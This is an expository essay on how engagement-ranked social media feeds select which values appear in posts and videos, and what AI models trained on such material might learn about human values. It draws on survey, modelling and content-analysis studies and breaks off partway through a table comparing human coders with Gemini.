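# Engagement-optimized media as evidence of human values for AI training

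## What feeds, values and training data are

Recommendation algorithms choose and order what people see on services such as Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube. They rely largely on engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time, and put the posts and videos a person is most likely to react to at the top. Developers also train and test AI models on some of this material, along with its likes and votes. What would a model learn about human values from posts and videos that went viral?

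A model trained on engagement-optimized media may get a fair picture of human values, since people react to things they care about, but the picture may also be lopsided. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* that feeds mostly serve the individual user's sense of agency, enjoyment and stimulation, and give less weight to values that concern society as a whole. Testing that claim requires specifying how a feed orders posts, what counts as a value, and how much people care about each value to begin with.

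### How engagement ranking works

Ranked feeds have similar parts across platforms, as Shiffman explained in *Trustworthy AI Ranked Feeds* for the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked inside social media companies. The first part gathers candidate posts. The For You feed on X (formerly Twitter) draws them from the accounts a person follows and from a global pool.

A model then estimates how likely this particular person is to react to each candidate, in each of several ways. Bernstein and colleagues list some of the predictions in the code that Twitter published: that the person will reply, that the author will respond to the reply, that the person will visit the author's profile, share the post, or mark it as uninteresting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the candidates by the total:

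score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight the platform gives to that reaction. Twitter was the first major platform to publish its version of this formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" score was also a weighted sum of likes, other reactions, reshares and comments. Weights can be negative. In the code X released in January 2026, a predicted negative reaction lowers a post's score, according to *X's algorithm source code drops* in the trade publication PPC Land. Some terms are amounts rather than probabilities. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial reading of X's code, reports a small weight on each second a person is predicted to spend on a post.

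The choice of weights matters a great deal. Take three posts with invented probabilities, and keep the weight on likes at 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 1 | Score if a reply weighs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's graduation photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| A clip of a ski jump | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| A jibe at dog owners | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

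With equal weights, the graduation photo comes first and the jibe last. With a weight of 10 on replies, the order reverses, although nobody's tastes have changed. The jibe overtakes the photo once a reply weighs slightly more than three likes. Such a setting is realistic, since a reply weighed far more than a like in Twitter's 2023 code, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). The formula has no term for pride, thrills or contempt, but its weights determine which of them a person sees first.

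The sum rarely determines the feed by itself. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists five adjustments that X makes after it. Platforms also remove posts that break their rules and survey users to find clickbait that people open but dislike. Companies test changes to a feed against measures such as the number of people who use the app each day, so even the parts that aren't based on engagement are judged by whether people come back.

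### The Schwartz values

Psychologists use "value" for a goal that a person holds across many situations and that guides their choices. The main model comes from Shalom Schwartz, who proposed ten basic values in 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same range of goals into nineteen narrower values and tested the new list on 6,059 people in ten countries.

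The nineteen values are arranged in a circle, like colours on a colour wheel. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, so one action can serve both. A skydiving holiday, for example, offers both excitement and pleasure. Values on opposite sides conflict, so a person who seeks excitement usually gives up some security. The theory specifies the order of the values but not the distances between them.

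The table lists the values in their order around the circle. The last column gives each value's typical rank in the largest recent survey, Schwartz and Cieciuch's *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2021).

| Group | Value | What it aims at | Typical rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-directed thought | Developing one's own ideas and abilities | 4 |
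| | Self-directed action | Deciding for oneself what to do | 3 |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change | 13 |
| On the border | Hedonism | Pleasure and sensuous gratification | 9 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | 10 |
| | Dominance | Control over people | 19 |
| | Resources | Power through wealth and other resources | 18 |
| On the border | Face | A good public image, without humiliation | 11 |
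| Conservation | Personal security | Safety in one's own surroundings | 8 |
| | Societal security | A safe and stable society | 7 |
| | Tradition | Keeping up family, cultural or religious customs | 17 |
| | Rule conformity | Obeying laws, rules and obligations | 16 |
| | Interpersonal conformity | Not upsetting or harming others | 14 |
| On the border | Humility | Accepting one's smallness in the scheme of things | 15 |
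| Self-transcendence | Caring | Devotion to the people close to one | 1 |
| | Dependability | Being someone those people can rely on | 2 |
| | Universal concern | Equality, justice and protection for everyone | 5 |
| | Preservation of nature | Protecting the natural environment | 12 |
| | Tolerance | Accepting and understanding people unlike oneself | 6 |

Researchers group the three border values differently. Schwartz and Cieciuch put hedonism with openness to change, face with conservation and humility with self-transcendence. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built feeds that users can re-rank by value. They put face under self-enhancement and humility under conservation. Findings about single values are therefore easier to compare across studies than findings about whole groups.

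Stimulation, hedonism and achievement are next to each other on the circle, in the half that concerns outcomes for oneself. Schwartz and colleagues define stimulation as "excitement, novelty, and change", hedonism as "pleasure and sensuous gratification", and achievement as "success according to social standards". The 2012 revision narrowed achievement to the wish to be successful in other people's eyes and dropped competence from the definition. A pianist who posts a competition medal is expressing achievement, while practising alone to master a hard piece is closer to self-direction.

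The standard questionnaire has 57 items, three for each value, and never uses the word "values". Each item describes a person by what matters to them, for instance someone who wants others to recognise what they achieve. Respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a six-point scale, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Because some people give high marks to everything, researchers usually subtract each respondent's own average from their scores. The adjusted scores show the respondent's priorities, and a score above zero means that they care about that value more than they care about their values on average.

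The questionnaire measures some values more consistently than others. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, the three achievement items were consistent enough with one another to meet the usual threshold for such short scales in only 27 of the 49 groups. The stimulation and hedonism items met it in the large majority. A weak correlation between people's achievement scores and anything in their feeds could therefore be partly due to how inconsistently the questionnaire measures achievement.

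### How people rank the values

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found that different societies mostly put the values in a similar order. In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, benevolence (which combines caring and dependability) came first. Self-direction and universalism tied for second, followed by security and conformity. Achievement was sixth of the ten original values, hedonism seventh (not significantly lower) and stimulation eighth, ahead of only tradition and power. On average, a nation's ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of the other nations, and the order was similar among schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54.

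In the newer survey, 53,472 people answered the 57-item questionnaire between 2017 and 2020. Caring and dependability again rank highest, and the two kinds of power rank lowest. Hedonism is 9th of 19, achievement 10th and stimulation 13th. In the typical group, people rate hedonism a little above their own average and stimulation a little below it. So the three values that critics most often associate with viral content are of middling importance to most people.

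This ranking is the best available standard for judging whether content over-represents a value. However, most of the newer samples are convenience samples, and tests of the questionnaire supported ranking values within each country but not comparing average scores between countries. Some populations also depart from the ranking. The African teacher and student samples that Schwartz and Bardi describe as black put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. American students surveyed between 1989 and 1996 ranked achievement second, hedonism third and universalism seventh. Much research on feeds recruits Americans, so a feed full of success and pleasure might look distorted compared with the world's priorities, but less so compared with those of its users.

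People may also hold a value without wanting to read about it. Someone who puts caring first may look after a parent all day and open an app in the evening for jokes. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that what users want in a feed may differ from their personal values, and in their second experiment they let people set the value weights directly. A mismatch between the questionnaire ranking and the content of a feed therefore doesn't prove that the feed fails its users. The mismatch matters more when a model is trained on the feed as a sample of what people care about.

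### Presence and amplification

To compare the values in posts with people's values, researchers need a way to score posts. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) defines value expression as the extent to which a post expresses attributes associated with a value, and scores it from 0 to 6. Under the scoring rules of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, a post that contradicts a value gets 0, as does a post unrelated to it. Content that grabs attention is easy to confuse with content that expresses the value of stimulation. A furious argument can hold a reader's attention for ten minutes and still score 0 on stimulation, because it does not present excitement or novelty as something good.

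People often disagree about these scores. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from real X feeds and found low agreement between raters. A standard language model agreed with individual raters even less. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used the same ratings and got a more favourable result for their model, GPT-4o, because they compared it with the average rating of each post. It missed that average by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for a single human rater. The model did worse than a human on three values, stimulation, hedonism and achievement. The gap was small, at most 0.21 points, but the claims about viral content are strongest for these values.

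The scores can be used to measure a value's presence and amplification in a feed. Presence is how much of the value the feed contains. Amplification is how much larger or smaller the value's share is in the feed than in the inventory, the pool of posts the algorithm could choose from. Suppose the inventory holds 100 posts, of which 40 express hedonism, 30 caring and 5 stimulation, and the algorithm shows ten. Four of the ten express hedonism, one caring and two stimulation. Hedonism is the most common value in the feed, but the algorithm has not amplified it, because its share is 40 per cent in both the inventory and the feed. Stimulation's share has risen fourfold, from 5 to 20 per cent, though it is still only half as common as hedonism. Caring's share has fallen from 30 to 10 per cent.

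A model trained on the ten posts learns from the values present in them, but the posts don't show how those values got there. Measuring amplification helps identify the cause and therefore choose a remedy. If the hedonism was already in the inventory, switching off the ranking would not remove it.

Getting the inventory is the hard part in practice, because platforms rarely show outsiders everything an algorithm could have picked. Epstein and colleagues collected each person's ranked For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, partly so that later work could measure amplification. The Following feed is a reasonable but incomplete stand-in for the inventory, since For You also draws on posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues took their inventory from For You. That suits a study of re-ranking, but those posts had already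 passed an engagement filter, so a comparison among them would miss the filter's earlier effects.

### How AI models learn from this material

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and attitudes common in those documents become easier for it to reproduce. Developers choose the documents, and some have used upvotes to filter them. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers first train it on example answers and often continue with preference data, which record which of two outputs people favoured. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those choices, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly.

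That second model resembles the predictors inside a feed, since both estimate what people will favour, but they can learn from different kinds of records. A rater who compares two answers sees both, usually with instructions about what makes an answer good. Likes on a platform come without instructions and only from people who saw the post. If a developer treats the more-liked of two posts as the preferred output, the result mixes people's taste with the algorithm's earlier choice of what to show them, because a post that hardly anyone saw had little chance to collect likes.

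## Why selecting for engagement should bias the sample

An algorithm that favours some posts over others changes the mix of values people see, and so the mix a model can learn from. The size of the change is simple to calculate, but it is harder to settle whether the change is a distortion, because that depends on how well engagement reflects what people want.

### The selection formula

A value's share among the posts an algorithm shows depends on its share in the inventory and on how readily the algorithm picks posts that express it:

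share among shown posts = share in the inventory × (average chance of selection for posts with the value ÷ average chance for all posts)

The ratio in brackets is the value's amplification. Take an invented inventory of 1,000 posts:

| Posts that express | Number in inventory | Chance of selection | Number shown | Share of inventory | Share of shown posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 300 | 2% | 6 | 30% | 19% |
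| Hedonism | 100 | 8% | 8 | 10% | 25% |
| Neither | 600 | 3% | 18 | 60% | 56% |
| All posts | 1,000 | 3.2% | 32 | 100% | 100% |

A hedonistic post has 2.5 times the average chance of selection, so hedonism's share rises from 10 to 25 per cent. A caring post has about 0.6 times the average chance, so caring's share falls from 30 to 19 per cent. Training data drawn from the shown posts would contain more hedonistic posts than caring ones, although users wrote three times as many caring ones. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because a million posts selected in the same way would still be 25 per cent hedonistic.

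The same logic covers value expression on a scale, such as 0 to 6:

average score among shown posts = average score in the inventory + (covariance of score and chance ÷ average chance)

The covariance is positive when posts that score higher on a value also tend to have a higher chance of selection. This can happen for hedonism without the algorithm detecting it, if posts about pleasure tend to have something else, such as bright pictures, that raises predicted engagement. If a value is uncorrelated with the chance of selection, its average stays the same however few posts are selected.

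So the formula predicts a bias wherever a value correlates with predicted engagement, but it doesn't show which values those are. Emotion is one reason to expect a correlation. Bernstein and colleagues cite research in which Americans preferred positive emotions and mostly posted positive content, yet were more likely to share posts full of anger, disgust or fear. Such posts may hold attention because they violate people's values. If so, many replies to a cruel post could come from people who care deeply about kindness, even though the post adds cruelty to the training data.

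### Undoing the bias, and where that fails

Anyone who knows each post's chance of selection can reverse the effect by weighting every shown post by one divided by that chance. Survey researchers use this method, called inverse-probability weighting, when they deliberately over-sample a small group. In the example, each caring post gets a weight of 50, each hedonistic post 12.5 and each of the others 33.3. The six caring posts then represent 300 posts, the eight hedonistic posts 100 and the remaining 18 posts 600, which matches the original inventory.

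The method requires knowing each post's chance of selection accurately. Someone who believed that hedonistic posts had a 4 per cent chance would weight them at 25 and estimate 200 of them, twice the true number. Outsiders who collect popular posts usually don't know these chances, but platforms are better placed. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), who worked with Twitter's data in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, noted that platforms commonly hold two sets of recommendations, one chosen by an algorithm and one sent at random as a baseline for experiments. Every candidate has the same chance of appearing in the random set, so those posts don't need reweighting.

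View counts are a rougher substitute. *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (Iyer, 2025) describes a recent preprint by Oswald and colleagues on the gap between those who produce political content and those who consume it. They recommend showing people view counts as well as share counts. Dividing likes by views would also help a developer. A post with 50 likes from 100 views has probably pleased its audience more than one with 1,000 likes from 10,000 views, though it ranks lower by likes alone. Dividing by views corrects for how many people saw a post, but not for the algorithm having picked the people most likely to react.

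Posts with no chance of being shown are a harder problem. Suppose 100 of the 300 caring posts are quiet updates about looking after a relative, which the algorithm never shows, while the other 200 each have a 3 per cent chance. Six caring posts still appear, but their correct weight is now 33.3, so they represent only 200 posts. The estimated inventory is 900 posts, of which 22 per cent express caring instead of the true 30 per cent, and nothing in the data shows that 100 posts are missing. Posts with a tiny chance of being shown cause a milder problem. A post with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000 posts on the rare occasion that it appears, so the estimate varies widely from sample to sample.

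A platform can avoid such gaps by deliberately showing some unlikely posts. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) modelled a system that starts with no information about a user's tastes. Optimizing for engagement signals led to large losses for the user. A policy that began with a mix of popular and niche items came close to the best possible result on both engagement and user benefit, provided the platform was patient enough.

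Weighting the data cannot recover posts that people never wrote. In the UK, 49 per cent of adult social media users actively post, share or comment, down from 61 per cent in 2024, according to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). Ofcom changed its survey method between the two surveys, so the fall is only indicative. The share of adults worried that their posts could cause them problems later rose from 43 to 49 per cent in a year, and some of Ofcom's interviewees had stopped posting altogether. Others preferred disappearing posts, which are less likely to end up in training data.

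### Who posts, and what they make

The inventory is therefore already a selection, and the effects of successive selections multiply. Suppose half the people on a platform value caring most, half value achievement most, and everyone posts about what they value most. If the achievement group posts twice as often, its posts outnumber the others two to one in the inventory. If the algorithm is also 1.5 times as likely to pick those posts, they outnumber the others three to one in the feed. Weighting that corrected perfectly for the algorithm's choices would bring the ratio back only to two to one, even though the groups are the same size. Selections can also offset each other, if the algorithm favours what the busiest posters neglect.

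A small minority of users does most of the posting. Pew Research Center surveyed 2,745 American adults who used TikTok in August 2023 for *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*, and observed the accounts of 869 who volunteered their usernames. The most active quarter had made 98 per cent of the group's public videos, and about half of users had never posted one. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier platform data from Reddit, where 3.1 per cent of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. Those accounts wrote 33.3 per cent of all content, toxic or not. That figure is partly circular, since an account that writes thousands of comments has more opportunities to write a toxic one. It is good evidence that a few accounts write much of the content, but weaker evidence that hostile people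 are especially talkative.

Some of the busiest accounts can't be people. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) reports accounts that posted around ten million comments a month on Reddit, and commenting became more concentrated as communities grew. A dataset weighted by volume may therefore include a lot of text that doesn't express any person's values.

The pattern appears on more than one site. Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, compared X, YouTube and the lightly moderated network Gab. Over five-day windows, they measured how unequal users were in how much they posted and in how many likes and comments they received. The inequality stayed broadly stable on each platform, and reactions were more consistently concentrated than posting. They attribute this to structural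 limits on visibility and attention. If they are right, a platform that dropped engagement ranking would still yield a sample dominated by a few accounts, although they observed existing platforms and didn't test such a change.

A small group of people also does much of the judging of content. On Community Notes, the X programme in which users write and rate corrections to posts, about 20 per cent of raters gave roughly 80 per cent of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). Preference data made from votes will therefore probably come disproportionately from enthusiasts.

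Concentration alone doesn't bias a sample. If the busiest quarter of TikTok users cared about the same things as everyone else, their videos would be repetitive but still representative. Pew Research Center found no significant differences by gender, party or education in who had ever posted. But Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used national election surveys to show that people post about politics more often the warmer they feel towards their own party and the colder they feel towards the other. When users are weighted by how often they post, Twitter leaned Democratic by about 45 percentage points in 2020 and modestly Republican in 2024, though its users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024. Political posts collected in those two years would suggest that public opinion had shifted, when much of the change was in who was posting.

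None of these studies gave posters the Schwartz questionnaire. It remains open whether prolific users care unusually much about stimulation, hedonism or achievement.

Those who do post adapt to the algorithm. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for recommendations and can put effort into quality or into tricks that take less work. In one case, the engagement metric is the sum of the two, so a trick adds as much reach as the same amount of quality. When the platform ranks by quality alone, creators end up using no tricks.

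Such adaptation makes amplification a misleading guide to an algorithm's total effect. If creators in the 1,000-post example notice that hedonistic posts do well and turn 100 of the neutral ones into hedonistic ones, hedonism's share of the shown posts rises from 25 to 43 per cent, with the same chances of selection. Its amplification falls from 2.5 to about 2.2 because the inventory now resembles the feed more closely. An audit that compared the feed with the inventory would therefore find a weaker effect, even though the algorithm's influence had grown.

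### When engagement and wants part company

In a feed, the chances of selection come from predictions of engagement. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do. Platforms rely mostly on revealed preferences, such as engagement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare platforms to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips whenever a guest empties it, whether the guest wants more or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

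Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. System 2 looks ahead, and its wishes count as what the person really wants. System 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. A session works like this:

1. System 2 decides whether to open the app, taking into account the whole session it expects, including the part it won't control.
2. Each item gives system 2 an average benefit v and costs W, the worth of whatever else the person could be doing.
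3. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q, which the model calls span. Once interest ends, further items bring no benefit but still cost W.
4. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, called moreishness. When it does, the person carries on automatically. Only when it doesn't can system 2 choose to leave.

Adding up the stretch the person wants and the stretch that follows gives two formulas:

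expected net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

expected number of items = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the person stays away and both are zero. The next table uses invented numbers, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
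| Is harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Is as hard to put down as the user will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

The sessions in the second and third rows are equally long, but one leaves the user seven times better off than the other. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish them. If the platform can change only how moreish its content is, making it more moreish lengthens sessions and reduces the user's benefit until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the longest sessions leave the user with no net benefit. When moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit rise together at first, then diverge.

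Besides impulse, engagement also misleads when content holds people for longer while giving them less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short one. The problem can arise without greed, since the modeled platform's only objective is to make its users happy.

None of this implies that content about one Schwartz value is more moreish than content about another. That is a further assumption, but it fits easily into the model, where a platform that mixes several kinds of content gets the weighted average of their moreishness, span and benefit. If clips about pleasure or thrills were harder to put down than posts about caring, a platform that adjusted its mix to lengthen sessions could drift towards the clips, even if its users were no happier.

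A developer who learns human values from engagement records inherits the bias in those records. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that high-volume behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. If so, the largest datasets would capture the least reflective behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2018) studied a method that infers people's goals from their actions. When the method treats people who have both an impulsive and a deliberative system as fully rational, it can infer the wrong goals and recommend help that makes them worse off. A version that accounted for both systems inferred the goals correctly. Behaviour can therefore still be informative if the developer has the right model of how people choose.

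### How much a reaction is worth as evidence

Milli and colleagues instead treated whether a user values a post as a hidden fact and each reaction as evidence about it, much as a psychologist infers a trait from test answers. "Value" here means worth to the user and is unrelated to the Schwartz values. The ideal score for a post is then the probability that the user values it, given everything the user did.

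The researchers couldn't directly observe whether a user valued a post, so they needed an anchor, one reaction whose meaning they were willing to assume. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a post they value. A like would have been a worse anchor, because people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation. The researchers then drew a network of which actions depend on which, and fitted it to three days of notifications that Twitter's algorithms had sent to millions of users. They estimated the remaining quantities partly by comparing these notifications with ones sent at random.

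From a starting probability of 0.5, a click raised the estimated chance that the user valued the post to 0.652, following a link raised it to 0.836, and replying raised it to 0.932. A long stay in the app was strong evidence when the user had entered through the notification (0.906), but not when they had clicked the notification from inside the app (0.641). A weighted sum of reactions would not easily capture that difference.

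These numbers depend heavily on the network. In an earlier version, a click lowered the probability to 0.316, because that network didn't account for people often opening a post before deciding that they want to see less like it. Adding a link between the two actions made clicks evidence for value instead of against it. The researchers judged the final network by whether its results looked reasonable, and didn't check them against what users said they valued. The high figure for replies also deserves caution, since the researchers point out that people reply to things that make them angry. If replies and likes favour different Schwartz values, as audits of ranking suggest, then choosing which reaction to trust also means choosing which values to favour.

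### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of engagement can argue that surveys, the alternative, lead people to describe who they would like to be. Someone who ticks "caring" in front of a researcher may still spend every evening watching motorcycle stunts, a choice that takes up far more of their time than ticking a box. People may also hide wants that they consider shameful or frivolous. Lee and colleagues observe that anonymity makes it easier to express socially undesirable views. They see this as a reason why social media misrepresents how common such views are, but it could equally mean that polite settings conceal some of them.

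People also forget or overlook things about themselves. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendations, found that 23 per cent of 698 readers had not included the category they clicked most in their stated interests.

Much engagement is deliberate. People follow accounts, subscribe and share posts under their own names. They can even withhold a reaction to influence what the algorithm recommends. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a person who wants calm music while working but gets drawn into livelier songs. In its model, such a person can steer the recommendations by engaging less often with what they don't want. This takes effort, but it means the engagement data partly reflects considered preferences.

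The model of inconsistent preferences also provides a defence of maximizing engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that doing so comes close to maximizing benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally worthwhile. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 0.05 and the benefit per item stays within 0.02 of 1.5, a user whose best session lasts ten items loses at most about 0.5 of a net benefit of around 5. The critics' conclusion therefore depends on some content being very moreish or some being much more worthwhile than the rest, which only data can establish.

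Platforms also look beyond the single session when they judge a change by how many people come back. In the two-system model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so visits are better evidence of benefit than viewing time. Users don't seem to be miserable. In a Pew Research Center survey, 85 per cent of TikTok users found their For You page at least somewhat interesting, though something can be interesting without being good for the viewer. Bernstein and colleagues note that engagement ranking may also bring together like-minded people from marginalized groups and so help them form communities, which a feed built for the majority would not do.

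On this view, the shift from 10 to 25 per cent hedonism in the first example is evidence of demand, because users wrote few posts about pleasure but readers wanted more of them. This is a good argument about what people like to watch, but a much weaker one about the values they live by. Even a perfect record of clicks would cover only the options that people noticed. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences from considered ones, which are the choices people would make with enough information, better options and sufficient self-control.

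### Predictions that separate the two views

The two views disagree about what users do and report when something changes. Most of the tests below come from Kleinberg and colleagues.

| Test | If engagement reflects what people want | If impulse drives much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the feed so that sessions lengthen, then survey users | Satisfaction rises | Satisfaction falls |
| Count visitors as well as session length | Both rise | Sessions lengthen, but fewer people visit |
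| Insert reminders to take a break | Most people carry on | Many leave at the reminder |
| Ask people how long they want to spend | The answer matches the time they spend | They spend longer than they want to |

The first test requires comparing versions of a feed, because checking only whether people feel better after their own longer sessions can be falsely reassuring. In the third row of the session table, moreishness has cut the user's benefit from 5 to 1. Yet beyond a certain length, longer sessions still go with higher benefits, because some of them are long for good reasons. This relationship reverses for long sessions only when moreishness exceeds span.

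Comparing autoplay's effect across kinds of content is also informative. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip probably creates a stronger urge to keep watching.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes the gap between survey answers and clicks as well documented. The gap could arise because people hide their wants from researchers or because they click on impulse, so its existence alone can't show which explanation is right. If people hide their wants, the gap should shrink when the survey is anonymous. If they click on impulse, anonymity should make little difference, but a pause before choosing should bring their choices closer to their survey answers.

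Researchers could apply the same test to the values in a feed by letting people choose tomorrow's posts today. If hedonism still made up 25 per cent of what people picked, the feed would reflect a real preference. If it fell towards 10 per cent, that would suggest that most of the excess came from impulse.

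## Which values popular posts and videos express

If engagement ranking favours pleasure, thrills or success, popular content should often express those values. Several groups of researchers have counted the values in posts and videos, some with human coders and some with language models. They mostly find that self-focused values are common, but they disagree about which is most common, and the answer depends partly on which coders or models do the counting.

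### Posts in X feeds

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured the values in the For You feeds of 47 Americans. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on all nineteen values, and the researchers added up the scores for each value across a feed of twenty posts. Posts near the top count for more, because people are more likely to notice them:

value strength = s₁ ÷ log₂(2) + s₂ ÷ log₂(3) + … + s₂₀ ÷ log₂(21)

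Here s₁ is the first post's score on the value, s₂ is the second post's, and so on. The first post counts in full, the second at 63 per cent, the third at 50 per cent and the twentieth at 23 per cent. A post with the maximum score for hedonism therefore adds 6 points at the top of the feed and 1.4 at the bottom. If every post had the maximum score, the feed's total would be a little over 42.

| Value or group | Value strength | Equivalent score per post (0–6) |
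|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 8.86 | 1.3 |
| Stimulation | 7.13 | 1.0 |
| Personal-focus values, on average | 4.14 | 0.6 |
| Social-focus values, on average | 1.55 | 0.2 |

The last column shows each strength divided by the sum of the position weights, which is about 7. Personal-focus values concern outcomes for oneself, and social-focus values, such as caring and tradition, concern other people and society. Hedonism and stimulation, both personal-focus values, were the strongest of all nineteen. They explain only part of the gap between the groups, because the other personal-focus values would still average about 3 without them, roughly twice the social-focus figure.

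Even the leading values are weak on average, since a score of 1 means that a post reflects a value only "a little bit". Most of the 212,663 posts the researchers collected for the same experiment scored 0 on any given value, although 94 per cent scored above 0 on at least one. A typical feed therefore mixes some clearly hedonistic posts with many that have nothing to do with pleasure. Feeds also differed widely, with a spread of about 4 points either side of the average for hedonism.

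If GPT-4o's labels are right, someone who inferred human priorities from these feeds would get them badly wrong, because people in most countries rank caring first and stimulation much lower.

The scores measure the presence of values in posts, and they can't show what X's algorithm contributed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take them as support for the argument that optimizing for engagement favours individualistic values. The scores would also fit a site whose users mostly write jokes and entertainment, where a feed in random order might look much the same. Stimulation and hedonism were the most common values in the full set of 212,663 posts, not only in the top twenty places, but all of those posts came from For You, so the algorithm had already selected them. What people use a site for probably matters as well. One of the thirteen people the researchers interviewed used Twitter for "unserious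 purposes" and saw more posts about news and helping people on Instagram.

### Influencers' pictures and videos

Popular accounts are another source of evidence, because a small number of them reach very large audiences. Gonzalez, Akgün and Vandenbosch (2025), in *The Values of Fame*, treat influencers as possible "value intermediaries" who pass values on to their followers. They examined how the pictures and text on influencers' Instagram profiles represent the Schwartz values. It is useful to separate the two because they can express different values. A photo of a beach bar expresses pleasure, while its caption may praise the years of hard work that paid for the trip. A model trained only on captions would then learn about the value placed on hard work but miss the value placed on pleasure.

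In *A content analytic study of the presence of brands and materialistic values*, Opree, Daalmans and colleagues (2026) studied 240 YouTube videos, one for each month of 2019 from each of the 20 most popular influencer channels in the Netherlands. Coders checked every video for fifteen signs of materialism, the belief that possessions are central to life, bring happiness or prove success. About 94 per cent of the videos had at least one sign, and the average was 3.9.

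That headline figure owes a lot to a low threshold, because a YouTuber who wears or uses something new already counts as showing one sign. The individual signs are more informative:

| What the YouTuber does | Share of videos |
|---|---|
| Is entertained by products | 62% |
| Shows, wears or uses something new | 59% |
| Shows that products make them happier | 35% |
| Focuses on the status or exclusivity of products | 26% |
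| Shows a social reward for using a product, such as a compliment | 22% |
| Stresses the importance of having the best | 6% |
| States that products are a way to show success | 1% |

Materialism isn't one of the Schwartz values, but enjoying products is close to hedonism, and displaying them as proof of success is close to achievement and to power through wealth. By this loose comparison, pleasure is much more common than success in these videos. YouTubers hardly ever claim outright that possessions prove success, though about a quarter of the videos dwell on status in some way.

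Materialism also varied by genre. Beauty and fashion videos averaged 6.8 signs, vlogs 4.7, gaming videos 3.3 and comedy 1.6. A training set of mostly comedy would express much less materialism than one of fashion videos, even if both came from equally popular channels. Advertising has some influence too. Videos that disclosed a sponsor averaged 5.0 signs, compared with 3.7 where the YouTuber declared that there was no sponsor, so a model would absorb some enthusiasm that companies paid for.

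Starovolsky-Shitrit, Neduva and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Nothing*, coded 885 TikToks by 91 influencers using the Schwartz values themselves. They found the influencers by asking children and adolescents whom they follow and asking chatbots for popular names. They took about ten videos from each account, including any pinned to the top of the page. Two trained coders marked each value in each video as endorsed, absent or confronted (contradicted by the video), and a third coder settled disagreements. In one video, an influencer who has never played tennis tries to return a professional's serves and keeps missing. The coders marked achievement as endorsed, because he is trying to succeed, and face as confronted, because he humiliates himself.

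The researchers also tested how well various AI models could reproduce the coders' marks. The table compares the coders with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which turned each video into a written script and then looked for values in it.

| Value | Videos that endorse it, according to the coders | Videos in which Gemini found it |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 36% | 45% |
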